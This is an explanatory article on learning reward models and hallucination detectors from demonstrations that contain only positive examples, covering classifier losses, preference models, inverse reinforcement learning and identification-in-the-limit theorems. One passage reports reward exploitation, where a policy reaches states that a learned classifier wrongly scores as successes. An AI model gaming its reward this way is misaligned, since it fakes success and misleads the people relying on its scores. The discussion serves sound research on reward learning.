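# Learning Reward Models from Demonstrations with Only Positive Labels

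## Demonstrations, reward models and the missing negatives

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot arm's attempt to close a drawer. Engineers use the scores to train a second system to behave in ways that score well. A reward model normally learns from examples of good and bad behaviour, or from pairs in which one example is better than the other. Demonstrations are recorded examples of good behaviour, so they don't include the bad or worse examples. Researchers who work on positive-only data study whether a usable reward model can still be learned when every labelled example is good.

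Collections that contain only good examples are common. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, point to work whose quality experts recognise at a glance but cannot easily score, such as an experimental protocol or a literature review. One of their test cases is the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health. Funded abstracts are easy to find, but no program can reliably check a new one. Robotics has a similar imbalance. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, note that recordings of success are increasingly abundant, while a robot's mistakes after deployment come without detailed scores.

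### Copying and scoring

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is an answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π gives that answer. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an expert's answer to it.

The plainest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to give the demonstrated answers high probability. Over n demonstrations it maximises

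log π(y₁|x₁) + log π(y₂|x₂) + … + log π(yₙ|xₙ).

Raising the probability of one expert answer from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1.6 to this sum. For language models, the method is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the SFT objective has the same solutions as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's policy to the learned one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same.

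Behavioural cloning needs no negative examples because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must sum to one, so raising the probability of the expert's answer lowers the total probability of the others. The training loss penalizes probability left on a harmless paraphrase and probability left on a false statement equally. In long tasks, small departures from the expert can also compound.

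A reward model r(x, y) gives each answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning against a learned reward, the policy makes attempts (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that scored well. The policy can therefore reach answers that no expert wrote down. Zeng and colleagues give this as part of the reason models trained with SFT alone usually do worse than models also trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes current practice as combining SFT, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which correctness can be checked directly. Verifiable rewards remove the need for a reward model, but only where a checker exists.

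### A classifier that accepts everything

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier f on 100 demonstrations to use as a reward model. Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that an answer is good. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which adds −log f for each good example and −log(1 − f) for each bad one. The demonstrations contain no bad examples, so the second term never appears. A classifier that outputs 1 for every input, including gibberish, therefore has zero loss, the same as one that judges every answer perfectly.

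Now add 100 labelled failures.

| Classifier | Loss on 100 demonstrations | Loss with 100 failures added |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 for everything | 0 | infinite |
| Outputs 0.99 for everything | 1.0 | 461.5 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 69.3 | 138.6 |
| Outputs 1 for good, 0 for bad | 0 | 0 |

Adding the failures changes the best constant answer from 1 to 0.5 and raises its loss to 138.6. The model can now improve on that loss only by telling demonstrations and failures apart, which would not have helped when it was trained on demonstrations alone.

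In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in image labelling, where an annotator names one thing in a photograph and never confirms that anything is absent. They found that a classifier trained with a loss that ignores the unmarked labels learns to always predict positive. The repairs all use assumptions about the unmarked labels in place of the missing annotations. The usual one treats every unmarked label as absent. This is mostly true, since most photographs lack most things, but the few wrong negatives can noticeably hurt accuracy. Cole and colleagues also tried giving the assumed negatives less weight, and constraining how many positives the classifier should expect per image.

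Using real failures as negatives does not solve the problem either, because the policy is trained to maximize its score. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can reach states unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which the classifier then wrongly marks as successes. According to the paper, the extent of this reward exploitation depends strongly on how the engineer supplies the negatives, and only negatives covering the entire range of possible states would rule it out.

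### Comparisons and grades

The usual remedy for language models is to collect preference comparisons, judgements that one of two answers is better. A sample record in NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, a software guide, holds two answers to a question about Germany's capital, with Berlin in first place and Munich in second. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into a probability of preference:

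P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means that people prefer A about 88% of the time, and a gap of 4 means about 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences probable, with a loss of −log σ(gap) per pair. A reward model that scores everything alike pays 0.69 on each pair. One that puts the preferred answer ahead by 2 pays 0.13. The trick of accepting everything no longer works.

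Comparisons between answers don't determine the absolute level of their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no predicted preference. A score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that "a reward is a comparison before it is a number". A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, since one is preferred even when both are bad.

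An example adapted from Zeng and colleagues shows how three kinds of signal differ. A student asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor about a late assignment.

- **Accepted only:** the data holds one courteous reply. Nothing indicates what a poor reply would look like.
- **Accepted or rejected:** the data also holds a reply that shrugs the matter off, marked as bad. Two courteous replies of different quality would carry the same mark.
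- **Graded:** scores, rankings or comparisons put the courteous reply above a curt one, and the curt one above the shrug.

### Rewards that explain behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A large set of reward functions can fit the same observed policy, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

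The worst member of that set is a reward of zero everywhere. Suppose a robot drives to its charging dock by the left corridor. This route is optimal if its total reward is at least that of every alternative. If every state has zero reward, every route totals zero, so the left route, the right route and driving in circles are all optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of further observation excludes this reward. Like the always-accept classifier, it gives everything the same score, which fits because nothing in the data is ranked below the demonstration.

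Amin and Singh separate two other ambiguities from it. The first is harmless, since adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number changes only the units, as with dollars and cents. The second is more serious, because the same behaviour may be optimal under two substantively different rewards in the one environment where the learner watched the expert. Watching the expert in other environments can resolve this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if experts also value some randomness in their actions, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, determines the reward up to a constant. Demonstrations that have already been collected may contain no such variation. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability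 in Reward Learning* (2022), the common response has been to add constraints or assumptions until only one reward fits. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to pick the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

A softer model of the expert breaks the tie with zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from all the behaviours the person could have shown, with a probability that grows exponentially with reward:

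P(demonstration) = exp(r(demonstration)) / sum of exp(r) over all the options.

(Their version also multiplies r by a number for how rational the person is, which is set to 1 here.) With four possible routes, a zero reward gives the demonstrated one a probability of 25%. A reward of 2 for that route and 0 for the rest gives it 71%, so a reward that distinguishes between routes now fits the data better. This is because the denominator includes the three other routes as alternatives the person passed over. But lowering the score of any undemonstrated route improves the fit, even if that route was just as good. Jeon and colleagues also warn that nobody observes the set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward.

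### Staying close to a reference policy

When engineers train a language model against a reward model, they seldom maximise the reward alone. They hold the policy near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The KL-regularised objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. For a given prompt the best policy has an exact form,

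π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write both terms of the objective as a single average under π. It rearranges into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_r.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 1% probability and a poor answer 99%, and the reward model scores the good one higher by 2. The optimal policy then gives the good answer about 7% probability with β = 1 and 97% with β = 0.25. A small β lets the reward model override the reference policy, even where the reward model is wrong.

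Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If an expert behaves like the optimal policy, the reward of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability of giving it and the reference policy π_ref's, plus a constant for each prompt. Zero reward then no longer fits every set of demonstrations equally well. It predicts that the expert behaves exactly like π_ref, so demonstrations that π_ref would rarely produce are evidence against it. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the expert behaves like the optimal policy.

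### Where contrast can come from

The policy's own attempts can serve as negatives without any labelling. Bou and colleagues trained a judge, itself a language model, to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference collection and not from the model in training, and used that probability as the only reward. They argue that surface features such as length and formatting stop being informative as the policy learns to match them, so the judge has to find deeper ones. On multiplication, a coding puzzle and a chemistry task, the method matched training with a correctness checker, given a capable enough judge and enough training. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also use the policy's output as negatives, but with a much smaller discriminator, a classifier that separates demonstrations from that output. In robotics, the Stanford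 CS 224R lecture slides *Learning Rewards* report that, with 50 demonstrations, direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time and reinforcement learning with a learned classifier 62%. The second policy also practised the task, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reward model.

Engineers can also make negatives by altering the demonstrations. Li and colleagues took captions of images from the web and changed one fact in each, such as the color of a fence from red to blue. Their reward model learned to score the original higher. What it learned depended heavily on the edits: two versions trained on separate halves of them tied on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. When Li and colleagues instead used model-written captions as negatives, the resulting reward model scored 36% on a benchmark of human preferences, which is below chance. Bou succeeded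 with model-written negatives, most likely because Bou's judge kept training against a policy that was losing its tell-tale habits, whereas Li's model-written captions differed from the human ones in author, length and style throughout.

Assumptions about the reward can partly replace negative examples. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions, so each demonstration can rule out candidates. Zhang and colleagues assume that the more closely a robot's movement matches the change predicted by a model of successful runs, in both direction and size, the better the movement is.

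People can also provide the contrast by labelling failures or comparing attempts. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For answers about images, Li and colleagues were more concerned that comparisons are expensive and that annotators disagree with one another.

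## Detecting false statements after seeing only true ones

Labelling failures takes expert time, so it would be useful to know whether a judge could do without labelled failures. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, answered this for an idealised case. Their detector reads true statements one after another and must decide whether a language model ever outputs a false one (a hallucination). They proved that no detector can do this for most collections of possible truths. A detector that also sees false statements labelled as false can succeed for every countable collection.

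### The game

A detector plays against an adversary. Both know the domain, which is a list of all possible statements, and a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Either list may be endless. Each candidate describes one way the world might be, and contains exactly the statements that would then be true. The adversary chooses:

- **A target set K**, which is one of the candidates and holds the statements that really are true.
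- **An enumeration of K**, the order in which the detector sees the true statements. Repeats are allowed, but every member of K must appear at some finite step.
- **An output set G**, which holds everything the language model can output. It need not be one of the candidates.

At each step the detector receives the next true statement. It can then make finitely many membership queries, which check whether a particular statement belongs to a particular candidate or to G, but it can't query K. It then outputs "all true", meaning that G lies inside K, or "some false". The detector succeeds in the limit if all its outputs are correct from some finite step onward. It gets no feedback on whether any output was correct or when it has reached that step.

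### Why detection is as hard as identification

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies a learner that sees the same kind of enumeration but has to identify K. Gold was motivated partly by the fact that children hear mostly valid sentences and few examples marked as wrong. A "language" here is any set of strings, so a set of true statements also counts. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a collection of languages allows detection in the limit if and only if it allows identification in the limit.

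In one direction, an identifier can be used to build a detector. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t statements of the domain. If any of them is in G but not in the guessed set, it answers "some false", and otherwise "all true". Eventually the guess is K and stays K. From then on, if G contains a false statement, the detector answers "some false" once t reaches that statement's finite position in the domain, and keeps giving that answer. If G contains no false statements, it answers "all true" from then on.

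The other direction has to deal with candidates that are too large. If a candidate lacks a statement in K, that statement eventually appears and rules the candidate out. But if a candidate contains all of K and more, every true statement fits it, so no example ever contradicts it. For the same reason, training on demonstrations can't rule out the classifier that accepts everything.

A working detector can remove these oversized candidates. At step t, the identifier takes the first t candidates and discards those that the examples contradict. It then runs a separate copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were the output set G. The detector eventually rejects any candidate larger than K, because it contains false statements, and eventually accepts K. The identifier guesses the first candidate on the list that passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come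 before K, so the guess settles on K.

### A case that no detector can solve

Suppose the candidates for K are the set ℕ of all natural numbers and the finite sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. Suppose also that the model outputs every natural number, so G = ℕ. The right answer is "all true" if K is ℕ and "some false" if K is finite. Asking whether a number is in G doesn't help, because the answer is always yes.

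Because the adversary knows the detector's rule, it can predict the detector's response to any sequence. It builds the enumeration in stages, ending each stage as soon as the detector gives the answer in the last column.

| Stage | Numbers shown | K, if the stage never ended | Answer the detector must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | {1} | some false |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, … | ℕ | all true |
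| 3 | the latest number, n, repeatedly | {1, …, n} | some false |
| 4 | n+1, n+2, n+3, … | ℕ | all true |

Later stages alternate in the same way. If the detector never gives the required answer in some stage, that stage continues forever and the detector fails on a valid enumeration. If it gives the required answer in every stage, there are infinitely many stages and every number eventually appears, so K is ℕ. The correct answer is then "all true", but the detector has answered "some false" infinitely often.

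A detector that always answers "all true" fails on every finite set, while one that rules out every number larger than those seen so far fails on ℕ. Gold's argument shows that no rule succeeds on every set in the collection.

### Angluin's condition

Some collections with oversized candidates are still solvable. Suppose each Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i, so L₁ is all natural numbers. L₁ contains all the other sets, so no example contradicts it. But the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies K. If K is the multiples of 6 and the first examples are 12, 30 and 18, the divisor goes from 12 to 6 and stays there. It can't fall below 6, since every example is a multiple of 6, and it must reach 6 by the time the number 6 appears. A detector can then check the model's output against the multiples of 6. It will accept a model that outputs the multiples of 12 and reject one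 that outputs the multiples of 4 when it sees the number 4.

Angluin's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages From Positive Data* (1980) gives the general condition. Each candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members such that no candidate containing the tell-tale is a proper subset of the first candidate. For the multiples of 6, the tell-tale is {6}, because the only candidates containing 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6.

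A learner can avoid guessing too large a candidate by waiting until it has seen the candidate's whole tell-tale. If the guess were still too large, K would contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of the guess, which the condition forbids. In Gold's example, ℕ has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of numbers with largest member n, the candidate {1, …, n} contains them all and is a proper subset of ℕ. The learner also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales, since their existence alone is not enough, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) stresses.

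Many ordinary collections fail the condition. For example, Gold's negative result covers the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues then let the detector see false statements too. The adversary now enumerates the whole domain and correctly labels each statement as true or false. Detection in the limit becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection whose candidates can be listed one by one.

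The detector in the proof outputs "some false" if any statement labelled false so far is in G, and "all true" otherwise. If G lies inside K, G contains no false statements, so the detector never outputs "some false". If G contains a false statement, that statement appears with its label after finitely many steps, and the detector outputs "some false" from then on. In Gold's example with K = {1, 2, 3}, it is enough for the number 4 to appear, labelled false.

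This detector does not use the true statements or the list of candidates. It only looks up known falsehoods and does not generalise from them, so its guarantee assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label. A robot's success classifier would need the same full coverage.

Karbasi and colleagues see the theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers train the reward model. It supports RLHF only partly, because people judge a tiny share of the possible answers and mostly give comparisons, not labels. The proof does suggest that labels are most useful on the model's own output. Only false statements inside G are evidence against the model, and experts will usually find one sooner by checking what the model produces than by labelling falsehoods it would never produce.

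### Producing is easier than judging

A policy trained on the same true statements has an easier task. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's game but asked the learner only to produce a new member of K at each step. They required every candidate to be infinite so that the learner could not run out of new members. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of candidates, without negative examples or feedback.

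One of their examples shows the difference. The candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of integers that run forever, either upward from a starting point or in both directions. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can safely produce 11, 14 and 17, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains these. It cannot tell whether −1 or 6 belongs to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that an adversary can prevent any learner from identifying K in this collection, so by the equivalence theorem no detector exists for it either.

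In other collections, the remaining candidates may have no unseen member in common. The general algorithm handles this in four steps:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that the examples contradict.
2. Call a remaining candidate critical if it is contained in every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Find the critical candidate that comes last on the list.
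4. Output a member of it that has not yet appeared.

The examples eventually contradict every candidate listed before K that doesn't contain all of K. The remaining earlier candidates all contain K, so K becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate after K is contained in K, so the last critical candidate is either K or a subset of it. The output is therefore correct even though the algorithm never determines which candidate is K. For the same reason, a model can learn to answer questions well without recovering the reward behind its demonstrations.

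Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the algorithm may lose variety, producing members from an ever thinner part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) found that, for a broad class of generators that includes models writing one token at a time, avoiding all errors while still covering every unseen member of K is possible only where identification is possible. Partial coverage is easier, and Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of K, in a precise sense of density, for every countable collection. They also construct an uncountable collection, too large to list, in which an adversary can keep any algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

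### From the theorem to real reward models

The impossibility result requires an infinite G. If G is finite, a detector can answer "some false" until every member of G has appeared among the true statements, and "all true" from then on. This works for any collection and needs no negatives. A chatbot with a maximum answer length has a finite G, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector for it. But this detector only memorises, so as a reward model it would reject every good answer that no expert had written down, and there are far too many possible answers to wait for them all. Success in the limit is too lenient a standard for a reward model, which has to score new answers after a limited number of demonstrations.

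A neural network of fixed size and numerical precision can represent only finitely many classifiers, and every finite collection is identifiable in the limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how weak this guarantee is using just two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner that guesses "even length" until it sees an odd-length string will eventually be right. But no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary can withhold the first odd-length string for as long as it likes. The learner also succeeds only because it prefers the smaller candidate, and the standard classification loss on positive examples doesn't create that preference.

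Real demonstrations aren't chosen by an adversary, but the obstacle remains even when they are drawn at random. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if a collection meets Angluin's condition, the probability of naming the wrong set can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. If it doesn't, then for every learner there is some distribution of examples under which that probability fails to approach zero. The distribution can make the revealing examples extremely rare.

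Learners do better if they know how often each kind of example should appear. Suppose a broad hypothesis predicts that 10% of expert answers will be jokes, and 100 independent answers contain none. If the hypothesis were true, the chance of this would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so the absence of jokes is strong evidence against it. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) describes an algorithm that corrects such overgeneralisation from positive examples with probability 1, under fairly broad conditions. This is harder for reward models because a perfectly good answer can also be absent when experts rarely choose it.

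Karbasi and colleagues suggest that future work address an easier question, whether the density of false statements in the model's output exceeds some threshold. This question still can't be answered in Gold's example, because almost all of G is false if K is {1, …, n} and none of it is if K is ℕ. The adversary's stages therefore work unchanged for any threshold between 0 and 1. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) considers another relaxation, in which the learner may give several guesses at once. In Gold's example, it is enough to guess both ℕ and the set of numbers up to the largest one seen. But a judge with both guesses still doesn't know whether to accept the next number.

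Allowing a small error rate doesn't generally remove the need for contrasting examples either. Kalavasis and colleagues recount a 1987 result by Natarajan showing that, even with such errors allowed, even a half-plane (all points on one side of a straight line) can't be learned from positive examples alone. Denis later added unlabelled examples, and nearly all the work that followed uses them to create negative examples.

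Karbasi and colleagues assume error-free data and leave noisy negative examples as an open problem. If even one true statement in G is labeled "false", their detector permanently rejects a model that makes no errors.

A single wrong example can also prevent learning from positive examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a world in which every statement is true except one. With clean data, a learner can find the exception because it is the only statement that never appears. If one example may be wrong, an adversary can show every statement, and the exception could be any of them. Pairs of statements known to differ in truth avoid this problem, even if neither statement is labeled. Every correct pair contains the exception, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of bad pairs. With clean data, however, a learner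 can identify fewer collections from such pairs than from positive examples, because the pairs don't show which statement is true.

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every countable collection, the probability of misidentifying K can fall exponentially as the number of correctly labelled random examples grows. The rate depends on the distribution, so the theorem doesn't give engineers a specific number of examples to plan for.

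Experiments suggest that a practical detector may need only a few hundred labels to come close to its best performance. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) tests a detector for words in a model's output that don't match an image. The detector is scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated word as more suspect than a random faithful one (0.5 is chance). It reached 0.936 with 50 labelled words of each kind and 0.969 with about 2,400. The test images were new but came from the same benchmark as the training images, so these results give little evidence of how well the detector would find unfamiliar kinds of error. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two detectors came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples, while a third did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500.

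The choice of negatives matters as well as their number. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) compares training on randomly chosen false answers with training on vetted ones that become harder to spot as training proceeds. For a 1-billion-parameter model, using the vetted answers raised the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed hallucinations and false alarms, from 0.528 to 0.664 on a medical test and from 0.446 to 0.611 on a general one. Because the comparison changes both the difficulty of the negatives and their order, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

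## Learning to answer well without learning which answers are wrong

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually produces only true statements, but nothing limits how many false ones it produces first. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, by Joshi, Li and colleagues, proves a limit for question answering. If the true reward is one of |R| known candidates and every demonstration is correct, their learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it is wrong. With a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes.

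### Many correct answers, one demonstration

A maths olympiad problem has an enormous number of correct written solutions, because they can differ in method, wording and punctuation. A training set might contain only one solution per problem. Joshi and colleagues want a policy that gives any correct solution to a new problem, whether or not it resembles the expert's.

In the simplest version, an unknown reward r*(x, y) is 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 if it isn't. The learner gets m questions drawn at random, each with one answer from the expert. The value V(π) of a policy is its average reward on new questions, which here is the share it answers correctly. The aim is

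V(learned policy) ≥ V(expert) − ε

for some small ε. A whole answer counts as a single action, so the compounding of errors over long tasks doesn't come into it.

Matching the expert's value can be much easier than matching the expert's choice of answers. If every answer to every question is correct, any policy gets a perfect score without data. But if there are infinitely many questions, we can't learn from any number of demonstrations which answer the expert would choose for a question that hasn't come up yet.

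### A small class of experts or a small class of rewards

To generalise to new questions, a learner has to assume something about how they relate to old ones. Theories of behavioural cloning usually assume that the expert's policy belongs to a small known class Π, and place no restriction on the reward. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a small known class R, so the expert can choose among correct answers in any way.

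Suppose each of 100 questions has two correct answers. One reward function can specify all the correct answers, but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different experts answer every question correctly, even if we count only experts who always give the same answer to the same question. A small class of reward functions can therefore correspond to a huge class of experts.

The reverse doesn't happen if the expert is optimal, meaning it always gives a best answer. For each policy in Π, we can define a reward that accepts exactly the answers that policy gives with positive probability, which produces at most |Π| rewards. The reward built from the expert's own policy accepts only best answers, so a learner that does well on it also does well on the true reward. Any method that handles small reward classes therefore handles small policy classes too, with no more demonstrations. In this sense the reward assumption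 is weaker. The argument fails if the expert sometimes errs, because the constructed reward would accept those errors.

### Where maximum likelihood works and where it fails

Maximum likelihood picks the policy in Π that makes the demonstrations most probable, as behavioural cloning does. If Π contains the expert and the expert is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's value falls short of the expert's by at most

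6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most about 6 percentage points. With a million candidate policies, the limit rises to about 10. The proof shows that the learned distribution of answers approaches the expert's, so if the expert is always right, the learned policy is rarely wrong. If the expert may err, the general guarantee weakens to the square root of the same expression, or about 25 points for the 1,000 policies.

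Someone who knows only R must first decide which policies to maximise over. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural choices fail.

One choice is to allow every policy that answers correctly under some candidate reward. Suppose the only answers are 0 and 1, and the two candidates are r₀, which accepts only 0, and r₀₁, which accepts both. The true reward is r₀, so every demonstration is 0, but r₀₁ also fits the demonstrations. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others is allowed because it is correct under r₀₁, and it reaches the highest possible likelihood because it matches every demonstration. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally common questions, this policy is right at most 1% of the time. r₀₁ is an oversized candidate, like those that cause a detector trained only on true statements to fail.

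This theorem is about what maximum likelihood permits. A policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network trained only on zeros would probably learn that policy.

Another choice is to allow one policy per reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that the reward accepts. There are then only |R| policies, but the likelihood can favour the wrong one. For example, suppose there is one question and two candidate rewards, a narrow one that accepts 100 answers and a wide one that accepts 101, with only one answer in common. The wide reward is the true one, and the expert always gives the shared answer.

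The narrow policy gives the shared answer with probability 1/100 and the wide policy with probability 1/101, so each demonstration slightly favours the narrow policy. After 1,000 demonstrations, its likelihood is about 21,000 times that of the wide policy. Yet it is wrong 99% of the time, because its other 99 answers are incorrect. Longer lists can bring its accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, and more demonstrations never help.

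Neither policy describes the expert, because the expert doesn't choose uniformly. A language model fine-tuned on the same data could learn to repeat the shared answer. The two theorems show only that a small R doesn't guarantee success for these forms of maximum likelihood, not that supervised fine-tuning fails on real data.

### Voting on the answer

In both examples, every candidate accepts a common answer, which is 0 in one and the shared answer in the other. A learner can find it with the plain majority rule, which keeps the candidates that accept every demonstration so far and gives the answer that most of them accept. If some answer satisfies all remaining candidates, the rule gives such an answer and cannot be wrong. Otherwise, the next demonstration must rule out at least one candidate.

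The majority rule therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes. This limit is poor for a large class, and it can't be much improved. Joshi and colleagues construct classes of 2d candidates on which the rule makes at least d − 1 mistakes, which is nearly half a million for a million candidates.

Their better algorithm gives each candidate a weight, which starts at 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

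1. For every possible answer, add up the weights of the candidates that accept it. Give the answer with the highest total.
2. Look at the expert's answer.
3. Set the weight of every candidate that rejects the expert's answer to zero.
4. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's own.
5. Leave the weights of candidates that accept both answers alone.

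Step 4 guards against mistakes that the learner can't see. If the learner's answer was wrong, the true reward rejects it and is therefore among the candidates whose weight doubles. If the answer was right, only false candidates have their weight doubled.

Here is a run with eight candidates, and r₈ is the true one. Each question has possible answers a, b and c. A dash marks a candidate that has already been eliminated.

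| Candidate | Accepts in round 1 | Weight after | Accepts in round 2 | Weight after | Accepts in round 3 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, r₂, r₃ (each) | a | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| r₄, r₅ (each) | a, b | 1 | a | 0 | – | 0 |
| r₆ | a, b | 1 | a, c | 2 | a, b | 2 |
| r₇ | b | 2 | b | 0 | – | 0 |
| r₈ (true) | b | 2 | b, c | 2 | b, c | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | | 4 | | 4 |

- **Round 1:** answer a has a total of 6 and b has 5, so the learner answers a. The expert answers b. The learner was wrong but doesn't know it. Three candidates drop out, and r₇ and r₈ double.
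- **Round 2:** a has 3, b has 4 and c has 3, so the learner answers b, which is correct. (The plain majority rule would have counted three candidates for a and two for b, and would have erred.) The expert answers c. Now r₆ doubles, although it is false, because it accepts c and rejects b.
- **Round 3:** b has 4, while a and c have 2 each. The learner and the expert both answer b, and no weight changes.

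### Why the mistakes stop at log₂|R|

The proof compares the total weight of all candidates with the weight of the true one.

The total weight of the candidates never rises from one round to the next. Let E be the weight of the candidates that accept only the expert's answer, L the weight of those that accept only the learner's, and B the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer whose accepting candidates had the most weight, so L + B is at least E + B, and L is at least E. Doubling the candidates that accept only the expert's answer adds E to the total, and removing those that the expert's answer contradicts subtracts at least L. In round 1 of the example, E is 2 and L is 3, so the total falls from 8 to 7.

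The true reward accepts every demonstration, so it is never eliminated. It rejects the learner's answer exactly when the learner errs, so its weight doubles with each mistake and is 2ᴹ after M mistakes. This can't exceed the total weight of all candidates, which starts at |R| and never increases. Hence 2ᴹ ≤ |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|.

The algorithm doesn't depend on which candidate is true, so the limit holds for every candidate that fits the demonstrations. In the example, the learner has made one mistake, in round 1 if r₈ is true or in round 2 if r₆ is true. It has not determined which, and doesn't need to as long as each new question has an answer that both r₆ and r₈ accept.

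The limit holds for any sequence of questions, even one an adversary picks. To get a policy for new questions, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm once through the m demonstrations and save the policy at every step. For each new question, they pick one of the saved policies at random. Since the saved policies made at most log₂|R| mistakes in total, the expected error is at most log₂|R|/m, or about 1% with a million candidates and 2,000 demonstrations. Neither the number of possible answers nor the number of correct ones affects this bound.

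### A good answer without a good reward model

The weighted vote gives every answer a score, as a reward model does, but only its top answer is dependable. In round 3, a and c both score 2, although a is wrong and c is right. Reinforcement learning on these scores would not train a policy to choose c over a.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish their method from inverse reinforcement learning because the weighted candidates only have to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's current behaviour, and none of them has to explain the expert's behaviour. They call this reward hedging, and they suspect that nobody can recover a good reward model from demonstrations without some other kind of feedback.

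The idea of weighting rewards goes back to Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), which Joshi and colleagues came across while preparing their own paper. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Syed and Schapire's method as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversarial environment picks a reward. A policy that does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class also does so under the true reward.

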